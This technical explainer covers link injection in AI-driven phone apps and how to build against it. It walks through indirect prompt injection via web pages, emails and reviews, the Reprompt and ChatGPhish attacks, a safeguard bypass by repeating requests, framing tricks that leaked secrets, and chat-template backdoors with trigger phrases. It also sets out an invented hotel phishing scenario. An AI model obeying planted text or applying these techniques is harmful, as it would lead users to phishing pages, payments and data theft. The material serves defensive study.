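# Link injection in AI-driven mobile apps: how URLs written by a language model lead to phishing, payments and data leaks, and how to build against it

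## How a model's text becomes a link that a phone opens

Link injection is an attack on apps that show text written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI assistants. The attacker gets a harmful web address into the model's answer, and the app then shows, loads or opens it on the user's phone. The user may end up on a fake login page or in a payment they never meant to make, or the phone may send private data to the attacker's server. The attacker doesn't have to break into the phone, only to influence what the model writes. The model writes text, the app turns some of it into links, and the phone opens them, all as designed.

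### The parts of a URL

A URL is a written address with a fixed order of parts. The general syntax comes from Berners-Lee et al. (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, a standard whose title uses the wider term for the same kind of address. Take an invented receipt page:

`https://shop.example.com/receipts/view?order=481&lang=en#total`

The scheme, `https`, indicates what kind of program should handle the address. The host, `shop.example.com`, names the server, and the path, `/receipts/view`, names something on it. The parameters after the question mark are an order number and a language in this example. The fragment, after the `#`, usually marks a spot within the page.

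To load this address, the phone looks up the host, connects to it and sends it the path and the parameters. The phone doesn't send the fragment, but a script on the loaded page can read it. The server's owner can see anything written into the rest of the address, even if the page doesn't exist. An address can hold almost any text because special characters can be encoded (a space becomes `%20`), so a link can carry private data off the phone.

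People misread hosts easily. The standard allows a user name before the host, separated by an @ sign, so `https://shop.example.com@login.example.net/` leads to `login.example.net`. Berners-Lee et al. foresaw this trick and asked apps to display the user name differently from the rest of the URL. The right-hand end of a host identifies its owner, so `shop.example.com.example.net` belongs to whoever owns `example.net`.

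Code can misread URLs too. Schemes are case-insensitive, so a check that blocks `tel:` but not `TEL:` can be bypassed. A `tel:` address also has no host, so there is nothing to compare against a list of trusted domains.

### From answer to link

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant when a museum opens. The model returns text, typically in Markdown, a plain-text notation that puts a link's label in square brackets and its address in parentheses: `[Opening hours](https://museum.example/hours)`. This is only text until the app's renderer, which is ordinary code, finds the pattern, displays "Opening hours" as a tappable link and hides the address. The label doesn't have to match the address, and can even look like a different web address.

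An exclamation mark in front of the same notation makes it an image. The app has to download an image to display it, and many apps do so as soon as the answer appears. This is an automatic fetch, a network request made without a tap. *LLM Response Rendering*, from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, describes how attackers abuse this. The attacker gets the model to write an image whose address is on the attacker's server, and the app requests it without a click, sending the data out in the address's parameters.

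An ordinary link opens when the user taps it, and the app's code determines where. The app can pass the URL to the browser, load it in a WebView, or hand it to the operating system, which looks for an installed app that can open it. A WebView is a browser window embedded in the app. The app controls what the WebView can do, and the window may not show the page's address. On Android, the app hands the URL to the system using an intent, a message that requests an action from the system or another app.

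Many assistants give the model tools, which are functions that the app runs when the model's output names them. If one of these functions opens URLs, a link can also open without a tap from the user. The operating system doesn't require a tap either. In the sample code of Apple's *Defining a custom URL scheme for your app*, one statement builds a URL and the next opens it. This is convenient when the user has just asked for directions home, but the same two statements also run when the address came from a web page that the assistant was summarising.

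David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that developers should imagine the attacker has direct access to each tool. By that measure, an "open URL" tool lets a stranger open any address on the user's phone. Google's guidance for app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate AI risks in your app*, classifies such cases as "excessive agency" and makes the developer responsible for safeguards such as consent and validation.

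### Which app answers

Once the operating system has the URL, the outcome depends on what kind of link it is.

| Kind of link | Example | Who can claim it | What normally opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | `https://example.com/content/12345` | No app needs to | The browser |
| Custom-scheme deep link | `exampleapp://content/12345` | Any app that lists the scheme | An installed app that lists it |
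| Verified link | `https://example.com/content/12345` | An app that the domain's owner has approved | That app, or the browser if the app is missing |

A deep link opens a particular screen or action inside an installed app. One kind, the custom-scheme link, begins with a word that the app's maker invented, called the scheme. Nobody owns a scheme. An app claims one by listing it in its own configuration, and the phone does not check whether another app has already claimed it. Android lets several apps claim the same scheme by design. According to Android Developers' *Create deep links*, the system opens the user's default app for the link if there is one, then the matching app if there is only one, and otherwise shows a chooser. On iOS, Apple calls the result of such a clash "undefined" and gives developers no way to settle it. Which app opens from a custom-scheme link in a model's answer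 therefore depends on what else is installed on the phone.

A domain does have an owner, and verified links rely on that. As described in Android Developers' *About App Links*, an Android app lists its domain and asks for verification. When the user installs the app, the system downloads a file called `assetlinks.json` from that domain and compares the fingerprint in it with the certificate that signed the app. If they match, links to the domain open directly in the app. Apple's version, Universal Links, needs a similar file on the website and a matching entry in the app. According to Apple's *Supporting associated domains*, phones check for a new version of the file only about once a week.

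The first and third examples in the table are identical. *Android App Link Risks*, from the German security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, uses the same address for both because the difference is in a file on the server. An app that is about to pass on an https URL therefore cannot tell from the URL's text whether a browser or another app will open it. From Android 15, a site's owner can also change the outcome later, without an app update, by editing the file to exclude certain paths from the app, though the file can never add to the links the app originally claimed.

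Verification also establishes less than the word suggests. It shows that a domain's owner approves of an app, and an attacker can own a domain. Lawrence Dean of Fraunhofer AISEC tested this on emulated phones, with a malicious app that had a properly verified domain of its own and then, in an update, laid claim to somebody else's. On Android 9, 10 and 11 a tapped link to the second domain opened the malicious app without any prompt, as long as the legitimate app was absent. On Android 12 and 13 the attack failed. Google had tightened the rules in version 12, and unverified web links now generally open in the browser. (The same Google guide also has them "almost always" bringing up the chooser, so a test on a real device is worth the few minutes.)

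### What a phone changes

On a desktop computer, users can check a link's address before clicking by resting the pointer on it. Phone users can't hover with a finger, but a long press may reveal the address if the app supports it and they think to try it. After the tap, a phone browser often shows only part of a long URL because the screen has little room for it.

A phone may have dozens of other apps that links can open, and people tend to stay signed in to them for months. A deep link can therefore open a shopping or messaging app that already treats whoever holds the phone as the account's owner.

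Google's Android Developers site recommends that a deep link take people to the content "without any prompts, interstitial pages, or logins", which is sensible for a product page. Elsewhere, it asks apps to check sign-in state and authorisation before exposing anything sensitive, and to compare each parameter with a list of expected values. Apple's *Supporting universal links in your app* gives a similar warning, even though universal links are verified. An assistant that passes on a link cannot check whether the receiving app's developers followed the security advice as carefully as the advice to remove prompts and logins.

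### Why the model cannot vouch for its own links

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The text can be in what the user types (direct injection) or in something else the model reads, such as a web page, a file or an incoming message (indirect injection). In David C's example of indirect injection, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it, and the model does. Indirect injection matters more for links because the person who plants the text is not the person holding the phone. Users seem to have little reason to attack their own phones directly, but a stranger can persuade someone to paste in a malicious prompt.

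Programmers faced a similar problem in SQL, the language of database queries, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. They solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes their success to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no grammar that allows this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C adds that a model only predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text so far, with no internal division between instructions and data.

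Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for the developer's instructions and for a stranger's web page. The word "help" gets the same numbers in both. Now let an ideal judge look at one such list and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the judge can reach is

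½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce the same spread of numbers and 1 when the spreads never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the judge still errs one time in twenty. Only a complete absence of overlap brings the error to zero, and for single tokens the shared vocabulary rules that out.

The model then applies attention, which blends information from the whole text into weighted sums. Untrusted text enters the same sums that produce decisions such as whether to call a tool. Training cannot guarantee that the model will ignore an attacker's request, because training covers only a finite number of examples and the attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways.

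The overlap is certain only for single tokens. By the time a model acts, its internal numbers also reflect each word's position and surroundings, and Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the overlap remains. The assumption seems reasonable, given how often published attacks succeed, and they state that their main impossibility result does not need it. That result is narrower than it first looks, because its central security property requires only that a model's decisions stay the same when the same content arrives in a different encoding. A model that obeyed every planted command, however encoded, would satisfy it. The theorem rules out a guarantee of this property but does not estimate how often attacks work. The most useful part for an app maker is the list of designs the theorem does not cover, which includes a policy engine, separate from the model, that decides which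 actions go ahead.

Measures inside the prompt still help. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* recommends wrapping outside text in markers and telling the model to ignore any commands between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such markers as good engineering practice but not a hard boundary. David C says they make attacks harder, and warns against filters for known bad phrases because an attack can be reworded in endless ways.

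It is harder to establish how often injection succeeds in real attacks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's view is that teams defend against it heavily, so few clear cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had not tried it much yet.

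### Model output as untrusted input

OWASP advises app makers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Android Developers advises them to "treat model output as untrusted content". OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user and validating its responses before passing them to other components.

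An app should therefore treat a URL in a model's answer like a URL in a text message from an unknown number. This applies even though the developer wrote the instructions and chose the model, because the app cannot tell which sentence on which web page shaped the answer. The check belongs in a link policy, which is ordinary code outside the model that opens the URL, shows it as plain text, asks the user or refuses.

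General advice on checking model output is not enough to make links safe, because most of it is about code. Android Developers recommends escaping characters such as `<` and `>` before an answer goes into a WebView. This stops a planted script, but a well-formed https link contains no script and still works after escaping. OWASP's 2025 entry on improper output handling mostly covers scripts, database commands and attacks on servers. Its closest example to link injection is a summariser that sends a user's conversation to an attacker. The 2026 edition moved the entry from fifth place to tenth and, according to Invicti, widened it to cover apps that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer, as a chat app does when it displays a Markdown image.

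## Tracing where URLs enter the model's answer and where the app opens them

A link policy can check only the URLs that reach it, so a developer or reviewer starts by making two lists. The first contains the opening points, the places in the app's code that load a URL or hand it to another program. The second contains the sources, everything that can put a URL, or an instruction to write one, into the model's input. A table of sources against opening points shows which outsiders can reach which actions.

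### The travel assistant and its table

This section uses an invented travel assistant for phones as its example. The assistant reads the user's e-mail and bookings, searches the web and answers in Markdown, which can include images. The developer runs the model on the company's own server, from a package that a third party prepared and posted on a public download site. A link in a newsletter can open the assistant with a question already typed in.

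The assistant can open URLs in four ways. When the user taps a link in an answer, the page opens in the app's WebView. When an answer contains an image, the app downloads it as soon as the answer appears. The model can call a function that fetches a web page for it to read, and the user doesn't see this happen. It can also call a function that opens the phone's payment app with the payee and amount filled in. This doesn't require a tap, but the user still has to approve the payment in that app.

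| Source | Who controls it | Link in the answer: needs a tap | Image in the answer: happens on display | Page fetch: happens without display | Payment request: happens without display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Any site owner | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| E-mail | Anyone with the address | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| Bookings | Hotels, airlines, agencies | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
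| Notifications, text on the screen | Other apps and their users | No route | No route | No route | No route |
| Question typed in by a link | Whoever wrote the link | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| Model package | Whoever last repackaged it | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| The model's own invention | Nobody | Guessed | Guessed | Guessed | Guessed |

"Chosen" means an outsider can pick the exact URL. "Guessed" means the model makes up the URL, and an attacker can only claim a likely address in advance. "No route" means the assistant doesn't read this source.

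Web pages, e-mail and bookings have identical rows because the app puts them all into the same text, where the model can't reliably tell them from the user's own words. A developer who believes that an e-mail cannot start a payment should be able to name the code that prevents it, not just an instruction to the model.

Searching the code for calls that load a page in a WebView, send an intent or ask iOS to open a URL will find most of the places where the app opens URLs. Others are inside libraries, such as a Markdown renderer that may download images by default or a chat component that may fetch a title and thumbnail for every link it shows. The WebView is also worth checking, because a page inside it can redirect the user or offer further links, including `tel:` and payment links.

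### Text that other people write

Text planted in everyday phone content can get models to act on it. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two frameworks that let a model operate an Android phone, each with two downloadable models, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. The agent received an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's events, but the content also contained an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and report it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent revealed the build number.

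| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar entry | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Text hidden from the user | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |

Each MobileRun figure comes from 20 trials and each Mobile-Use figure from five, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that the choice of model and framework matters a lot, but attacks through web pages worked in every combination. The note was a grocery list that included the build number as an item to fetch. In MobileRun, Qwen3.6 followed only a quarter of the planted notifications but followed the grocery list in 18 of 20 trials, perhaps because the instruction looked like part of the job.

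The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 started on the calendar attack in two of the five trials but never completed it. That attack needed several steps, while a link attack may need only one, since the damage can be done once the app has requested the URL.

The planted instruction did not ask for a URL, and the researchers did not test e-mail. But the body of an e-mail reaches a model the same way a note or calendar entry does, and anyone who knows the user's address can send one. Calendar entries are nearly as open to outsiders, and researchers have already used invitations to steer Google's Gemini. Bookings come from businesses, but they often have a free-text field for special requests or directions, which the assistant also reads.

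### Text too faint to see

The travel assistant's "no route" row would change if the developer added a feature that reads the screen. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied five Android agent frameworks that work from screenshots. A malicious app on the same phone can draw a transparent layer of text over everything else. People stop noticing such text below roughly 5% opacity, but at 2%, six models each read it in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts.

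Attackers can also hide text behind a phone's rounded screen corners, because the screenshot is still a full rectangle. On a Google Pixel 4, the hidden strip is about 78 pixels wide at twelve pixels from the edge, enough for a few short words. The agents also read a command placed there.

The faint text was a harmless sentence, so that test measured only whether the model could read such text, not whether it would follow instructions in it. The hidden-text row in the experiment by Deivasigamani and colleagues partly fills this gap. The instruction was visible only through Android's accessibility interface, which screen readers use, and the agents carried it out in 40% to 95% of trials. Still, the faint-text attack requires a malicious app with permission to draw over other apps. For link injection, it seems a smaller worry than e-mail, which an attacker can use without installing anything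 on the phone.

### Links that arrive with a question already typed

Many assistants accept a question inside a URL, often in a parameter called `q`, so that websites can offer shortcuts to them. *Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack that used this feature against Microsoft's Copilot Personal. When the victim clicked a link to the genuine Copilot address, Copilot immediately ran the question in the parameter in the victim's signed-in session. The question led Copilot to put personal details into a web address and then request that address from the attacker's server.

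Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such requests, but it covered only the first one, so the researchers had Copilot do everything twice. The server's replies then supplied further instructions, so nobody could tell from the link what the attacker wanted. The theft continued even after the victim closed the chat.

TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. The attack did not affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a separate flaw in that version was reported in June. Varonis found that one crafted link could steal a victim's e-mails, calendar events and files from it, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. The software vendor Hexnode explains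 that the link combined the question with an undocumented parameter that made the question run without further action. Microsoft patched both of these later flaws.

Three such findings in eight months suggest that the weakness lies in the feature as much as in any one bug. The model receives a question from a link as the user's own message, so a rule to ignore commands in web pages and mail doesn't apply to it. The travel assistant should put the question in the text box and wait for the user to send it. Varonis advises users to read such questions before sending them, and vendors to treat them as untrusted throughout, including in follow-up requests. A long question may not fit in a phone's text box, so a cautious developer could also withhold the page-fetch and payment functions until the user has typed something.

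### A tampered model package

Developers who run their own model often download it as a single file that also includes a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the format the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts an extra instruction ahead of the developer's own. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

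They tested eighteen models from seven families, using the clean and the altered template, each with and without the phrase. The phrase was an ordinary request for references, and the inserted instruction told the model to include a particular URL. The models wrote the URL only when the altered template and the phrase were used together, and then in 90% of answers on average. The rate was 81% when the instruction asked for the URL inside an HTML comment, which readers don't see, and 67% when it asked for an encoded version.

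Ordinary testing won't find this, even if a team puts thousands of questions to the travel assistant, because without the phrase the model receives the same input as before. The altered files also passed the security scans of Hugging Face, the largest public site for such models. Comparing templates is more promising. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million files of this type on the site but only 3,130 distinct templates, so a developer can check whether a package's template matches the one from the model's original maker. Developers whose apps call a hosted model have to trust the provider to make this check.

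### Addresses the model makes up

The problem in the last row of the table can start without an attacker. When asked for a login page, a model may write a plausible address that doesn't exist or belongs to someone else.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a 2025 test in which the security company Netcraft asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, in words an ordinary user might choose. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. These figures don't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own, because they count each domain once, however often it appeared. If the models gave the right domains more often than the wrong ones, the risk per answer may be much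 lower.

Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test in June 2026. It gave two small models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million URLs. About 37% led nowhere, and security databases already listed 0.61% as malicious. The team wrote the prompts to draw out errors, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. Even at the models' lowest randomness setting, 35% of the URLs led nowhere, compared with 43% at the highest.

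Most of the dead addresses pose little danger. Half were invented pages on real domains and another 40% were invented subdomains of real domains, where normally only the domain's owner can publish anything. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,600 URLs or 4% of the total, were on domains that anyone could register. Unit 42 also gives a headline figure of about 250,000 registrable domains, which is hard to reconcile with this count because 87,600 URLs cannot contain 250,000 different domains.

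Citations are closer to normal use. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the URLs that ten assistants cited in their answers to research questions. Depending on the assistant, 3% to 13% of the URLs did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The rate was 10.7% for assistants that write long research reports and 4.8% for those that run a quick search.

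Models get URLs wrong most often for things that are new or obscure. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models asked for code repositories newer than their training data invented the address almost every time. Netcraft found more wrong addresses for regional banks and credit unions than for global brands. So the travel assistant's URLs are probably more reliable for a major airline than for a hotel that opened last month or a rural bus company.

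Web search helps only when the model uses it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models. One model searched the web for 14% of the prompts and another for 83%. Giving a model the search instructions written for another changed its search habits somewhat, but by less than the models differed from one another. Search can also find the wrong page. Netcraft saw the AI search engine Perplexity answer a question about logging in to the American bank Wells Fargo by listing a phishing page, hosted on a free service, above the real site.

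Checking that a link works is only a partial remedy. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each URL, and broken links fell below 1% in all three. But a phishing page also loads without errors, so it would pass the check. The check also requests the address, which sends any private data in the URL to the server. For login pages, it is better for ordinary code in the travel assistant to fill in the link from a stored list of airline and hotel addresses.

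### Signs of real use

Attackers are already trying some of these routes. In October 2026 the security company Malwarebytes described phishing emails aimed at AI assistants. Netcraft counted more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a documentation host, and believes attackers tuned them for chatbots. That is plausible but hard to prove, since tidy documentation pages also appeal to human readers.

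In February 2026, Unit 42's models invented a domain for a national postal service. Someone registered it 51 days later and used it to hand out a malicious Android app. The case shows that models and criminals arrive at the same names, but not that the criminals got them from a model, though Unit 42 sees it as proof that criminals are exploiting invented addresses. Another of its examples suggests that criminals can choose such names independently. A fake site for a bank in the United Arab Emirates had been running for 11 months before Unit 42's models came up with its address, which was the bank's name followed by "business", an easy guess for anyone. How the criminal chose the name makes little difference to users if the assistant sends them to the site.

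The Copilot flaws and the altered templates came to light through researchers, whose accounts give no victims.

### What filters and instructions can do

Developers can try to stop harmful text before it affects the answer, usually with a firmer instruction to the model or a detector (a separate model or classifier that looks for planted commands). Rahman and Kim (2026) tested both in *The Framing Gap*. They gave a model a token, told it to keep the token secret and asked it to summarise a web page containing text meant to make it send the token to an outside server.

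GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ignored all ten types of openly worded attack, so a developer who tested only those would have found no leaks. It did much worse when the page presented the same leak as a routine step, such as adding a checksum (a short code for detecting errors) to an address. With the strongest wordings, it leaked the token in every trial. Others failed, but an attacker who tried three versions of the checksum trick had about a 96% chance that at least one would work.

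The detector, a smaller model, checked each page only for an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages and none of the clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound because they had told the detector exactly what to look for. They also didn't test it on pages written to fool it.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect. With an ordinary confidentiality rule, GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9% of the disguised attacks. A rule that listed forbidden actions and added "in any form" reduced this to 0 of 120. Without those three words, the token leaked in 39 of 80 attacks, or 48.8%. Two runs of an identical test gave 31.9% and 40%, so chance may explain part of the gap between the shorter list and the ordinary rule, but the shorter list clearly didn't solve the problem. Both the rule and the detector also dealt only with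 secrets. When the travel assistant recommends a fake booking site, no secret leaves the phone, and the page that led it there may contain only a convincing link and no instruction.

Other defences at this stage gave mixed results. A model trained to resist injection still leaked in 32.5% of the disguised attacks. The finished ChatGPT product leaked in none of 48 trials, though Rahman and Kim could not tell which of its protections was responsible. Researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, succeeded in 76 of 100 attempts against Apple's on-device model, which Apple later hardened. Asking the model to vet the links is also unreliable. In *MalURLBench* (2026), malicious URLs disguised by changing only the subdomain, path or parameters often got past 12 popular models.

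These measures are worth having because they make attacks rarer and harder, but they can't be the security boundary, partly because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter and a careful instruction together stop 98% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 different e-mails still has about an 87% chance that at least one gets through. Filters on incoming text also don't cover every case in the table. When the model invents an address, there is no planted text to find, and a tampered template adds its instruction inside the model package, after the filter has run.

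Rahman and Kim also tried a check that blocked sending anything to a server not on a short list, regardless of the page's wording or the message's content. No attack in their tests got past it, however they phrased the request or encoded the token, because the check depended only on the destination. It would also have blocked every legitimate server missing from the list.

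## Phishing links shown in the assistant's own voice

Some harmful links will get past the filters and into an answer, and their effect then depends largely on how the app displays them. Phishing means posing as someone the victim trusts in order to get a password or payment details. A phisher who sends an e-mail has to create the whole disguise, but a link in a chat app gets much of it from the layout and tone of the assistant's answer.

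### What a link gains by appearing in an answer

An e-mail from a stranger comes with a sender's address, and perhaps a spam warning or some clumsy wording. An assistant's summary of the e-mail removes these signs. The model rewrites the message in its usual style, the app displays it in the same typeface as every other answer, and the user can't see that an outsider chose the link. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a March 2026 report on Microsoft's Copilot by the security company Permiso, calls this "trust transfer" and argues that people have learned to distrust e-mails but not the summary panel above them.

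That sounds right, but Permiso did not test it on users, and the closest experiments only partly support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States the same answers to search questions, presented to some as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the AI version less, but adding reference links raised their trust in it, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. Those who trusted the answers more also clicked more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even random citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

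Neither experiment involved a login page. Li and Aral compared AI answers with search results, whereas Permiso compares them with e-mail, which people probably trust less than either. Still, a phishing link may help the attacker both by leading to the fake page and by making the answer around it look well sourced.

Trust also depends on the task. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, gave 15 people a chatbot that they had secretly altered to give bad security advice on some tasks. Participants' trust in it was related to how familiar the task was and how confident they were in their own judgement. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result fits travel, since someone who has never stayed at a particular hotel doesn't know whether it asks guests to confirm.

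Criminals already exploit the trust people place in ChatGPT's own site. Origo's *Vigyázz, már a valódi ChatGPT-oldalon is csapdába csalhatnak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a case that the security company Huntress uncovered. Attackers created a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can configure and share, named "Plus 5.6". It answered almost every question by saying that the main service had problems and linking to an alternative page. That page imitated a security check and asked visitors to run a Windows command that could install a remote-control program. Huntress examined at least 40 incidents connected with these pages and confirmed in two that the victim had come through the custom GPT. OpenAI removed it by 25 September, and two days later Huntress found another.

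Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team described a similar campaign in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), which put a fake outage notice in a shared ChatGPT conversation. Neither campaign needed prompt injection, because the attackers wrote the chatbot or the conversation themselves. Both targeted computers, but the two confirmed victims show that some people follow a link because an assistant offers it.

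### ChatGPhish

Permiso next tested web pages, in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. The researchers added a short block of text to the front page of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The text required any summary to follow a fixed format, with a normal summary first and an account notice second. They then opened the page in Firefox and chose the option to summarise it with ChatGPT. Firefox passed the page's text to ChatGPT, which wrote a real summary of the project and continued straight into the notice. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted itself, so it didn't depend on GitHub. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, since the browser only delivers the text.

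The researchers obtained four results from this set-up.

- ChatGPT's web page turned the attacker's Markdown link into a clickable one, with nothing to show that it came from the summarised page.
- The notice imitated an account alert. It reported that a new device had joined the user's account and offered a link to click.
- With a different block of text, the answer contained a QR code, a square barcode that holds a URL. ChatGPT's page fetched the image from the attacker's storage and displayed it under the word "Account". A user who scans it continues on a phone, where the computer's link previews, blocklists and password manager can't check the destination.
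- An image behind a URL shortener reported on the reader. Each time the answer appeared, the attacker's server received the reader's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the type of browser, sometimes the referring page, and the exact time. An attacker who sends a page to one person can confirm in this way that the person read it through ChatGPT.

Permiso published demonstrations without a success rate, so it's unclear how often ChatGPT would have ignored the planted text.

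Permiso reported the problem through OpenAI's bug-reporting programme on 29 April. The report's title also named cross-site scripting (attacker code running in the page), which the published account doesn't demonstrate. OpenAI replied on 30 April that it could not reproduce the problem from the details supplied. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which the programme first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published three weeks later.

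According to Origo's *Riasztást adtak ki, súlyosan sebezhető a ChatGPT* (2026), the researchers dispute that the second report was a duplicate, and OpenAI did not answer questions from the news site The Register. If it was a duplicate, OpenAI had known about the problem for longer than the timeline suggests. In *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), eWeek inferred from the timeline that OpenAI had not fixed the problem by 31 May. OpenAI seems not to have publicly announced a fix since, though it may have made one without saying so.

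Microsoft, by contrast, reproduced the Copilot problem within five days of Permiso's report in January and finished its fixes on 11 March. It had traced part of the cause to how certain apps displayed and handled links, and an app maker can change that code without waiting for a better model.

### What carries over to a phone

Permiso demonstrated ChatGPhish only on ChatGPT's website in a desktop browser. A phone app has its own display code, which may treat links and images differently. Permiso's results also varied within a single product, Copilot. When Permiso planted text in a longer, natural-looking e-mail, Outlook's summary button sometimes gave a normal summary, and the chat pane beside it usually ignored the text. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the planted text. A developer therefore can't infer from the website's behaviour whether an app is vulnerable.

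The same basic mechanism can work on a phone. If an app passes outside text to a model and turns the model's Markdown into links, an attacker can try to make it display a live link and a fake alert. If the app also loads images automatically, the tracking image works too, and reveals information about the phone's connection instead of the computer's.

QR code phishing changes the most between desktop and mobile. People rarely scan their own phone's screen, and a tappable link serves the attacker better. But many phones can read a code in a picture after a long press, and users of a travel assistant expect to see codes because boarding passes and hotel check-ins use them. The assistant should show only codes from tickets stored in the app, never codes from web pages. When someone scans a malicious code on a desktop screen, the page also opens on their phone, where the browser and password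 manager can at least check it.

### A booking that needs confirming

Suppose the travel assistant's user has booked a room at the invented Seaview hotel, whose website is `seaview.example`. The attacker owns `guest-desk.example`.

1. The attacker posts a guest review on the hotel's own page. Part of it addresses AI assistants and asks them to end any summary with a booking notice.
2. The user asks when check-in starts, and the assistant fetches the hotel's page, including the reviews.
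3. The model answers correctly that check-in starts at 3 pm. It adds that the hotel will release the room unless the guest confirms this evening. Because the assistant also reads bookings, the model can include the user's real dates.
4. The model writes a link labelled "Confirm your booking" that leads to `https://seaview.example.guest-desk.example/confirm`. The app displays the label and hides the URL.
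5. The user taps, and a copy of the hotel's login page opens in the app's WebView. There is no address bar, so the only name above the page is the travel assistant's.
6. The user enters a password, and then a card number to hold the room. The page sends both to the attacker and redirects to the real hotel site, so nothing seems wrong.

If the review states that guests must confirm at the attacker's URL, a faithful summary will repeat that URL, even if nothing in the review is addressed to the model.

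### What password managers and passkeys still catch

A password manager stores the website's domain with each password and offers to fill it in only where the domain matches. It won't offer the hotel password on `guest-desk.example`, however closely the page copies the hotel's. The missing offer is the user's only warning, though, and a user in a hurry can still copy the password across by hand. Some users also type passwords from memory.

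Passkeys are stronger because they replace the password with a cryptographic key that the phone will use only on the domain it belongs to. The user doesn't type a password, so the fake page can't collect one. The attacker can still claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead, which works if the hotel accepts both. Neither tool protects a card or passport number that the user types into the page, and in the Seaview example the card number may be all the attacker wants.

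WebViews weaken both protections. A passkey for the hotel's site won't normally work in another company's WebView unless the hotel has approved the app, in a file much like the one that verified links use. Password managers may also not offer a saved password there, even on the genuine page. A user who logs in to the real Seaview site inside the travel assistant may therefore have to type a password, and learns to expect to do so.

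### Show the real domain

The travel assistant should use ordinary code to extract the domain from each URL and print it next to the link, whatever label the model wrote. This defeats a label that imitates a web address. In the Seaview example, it also gives the user a first chance to notice that the link doesn't lead to the hotel.

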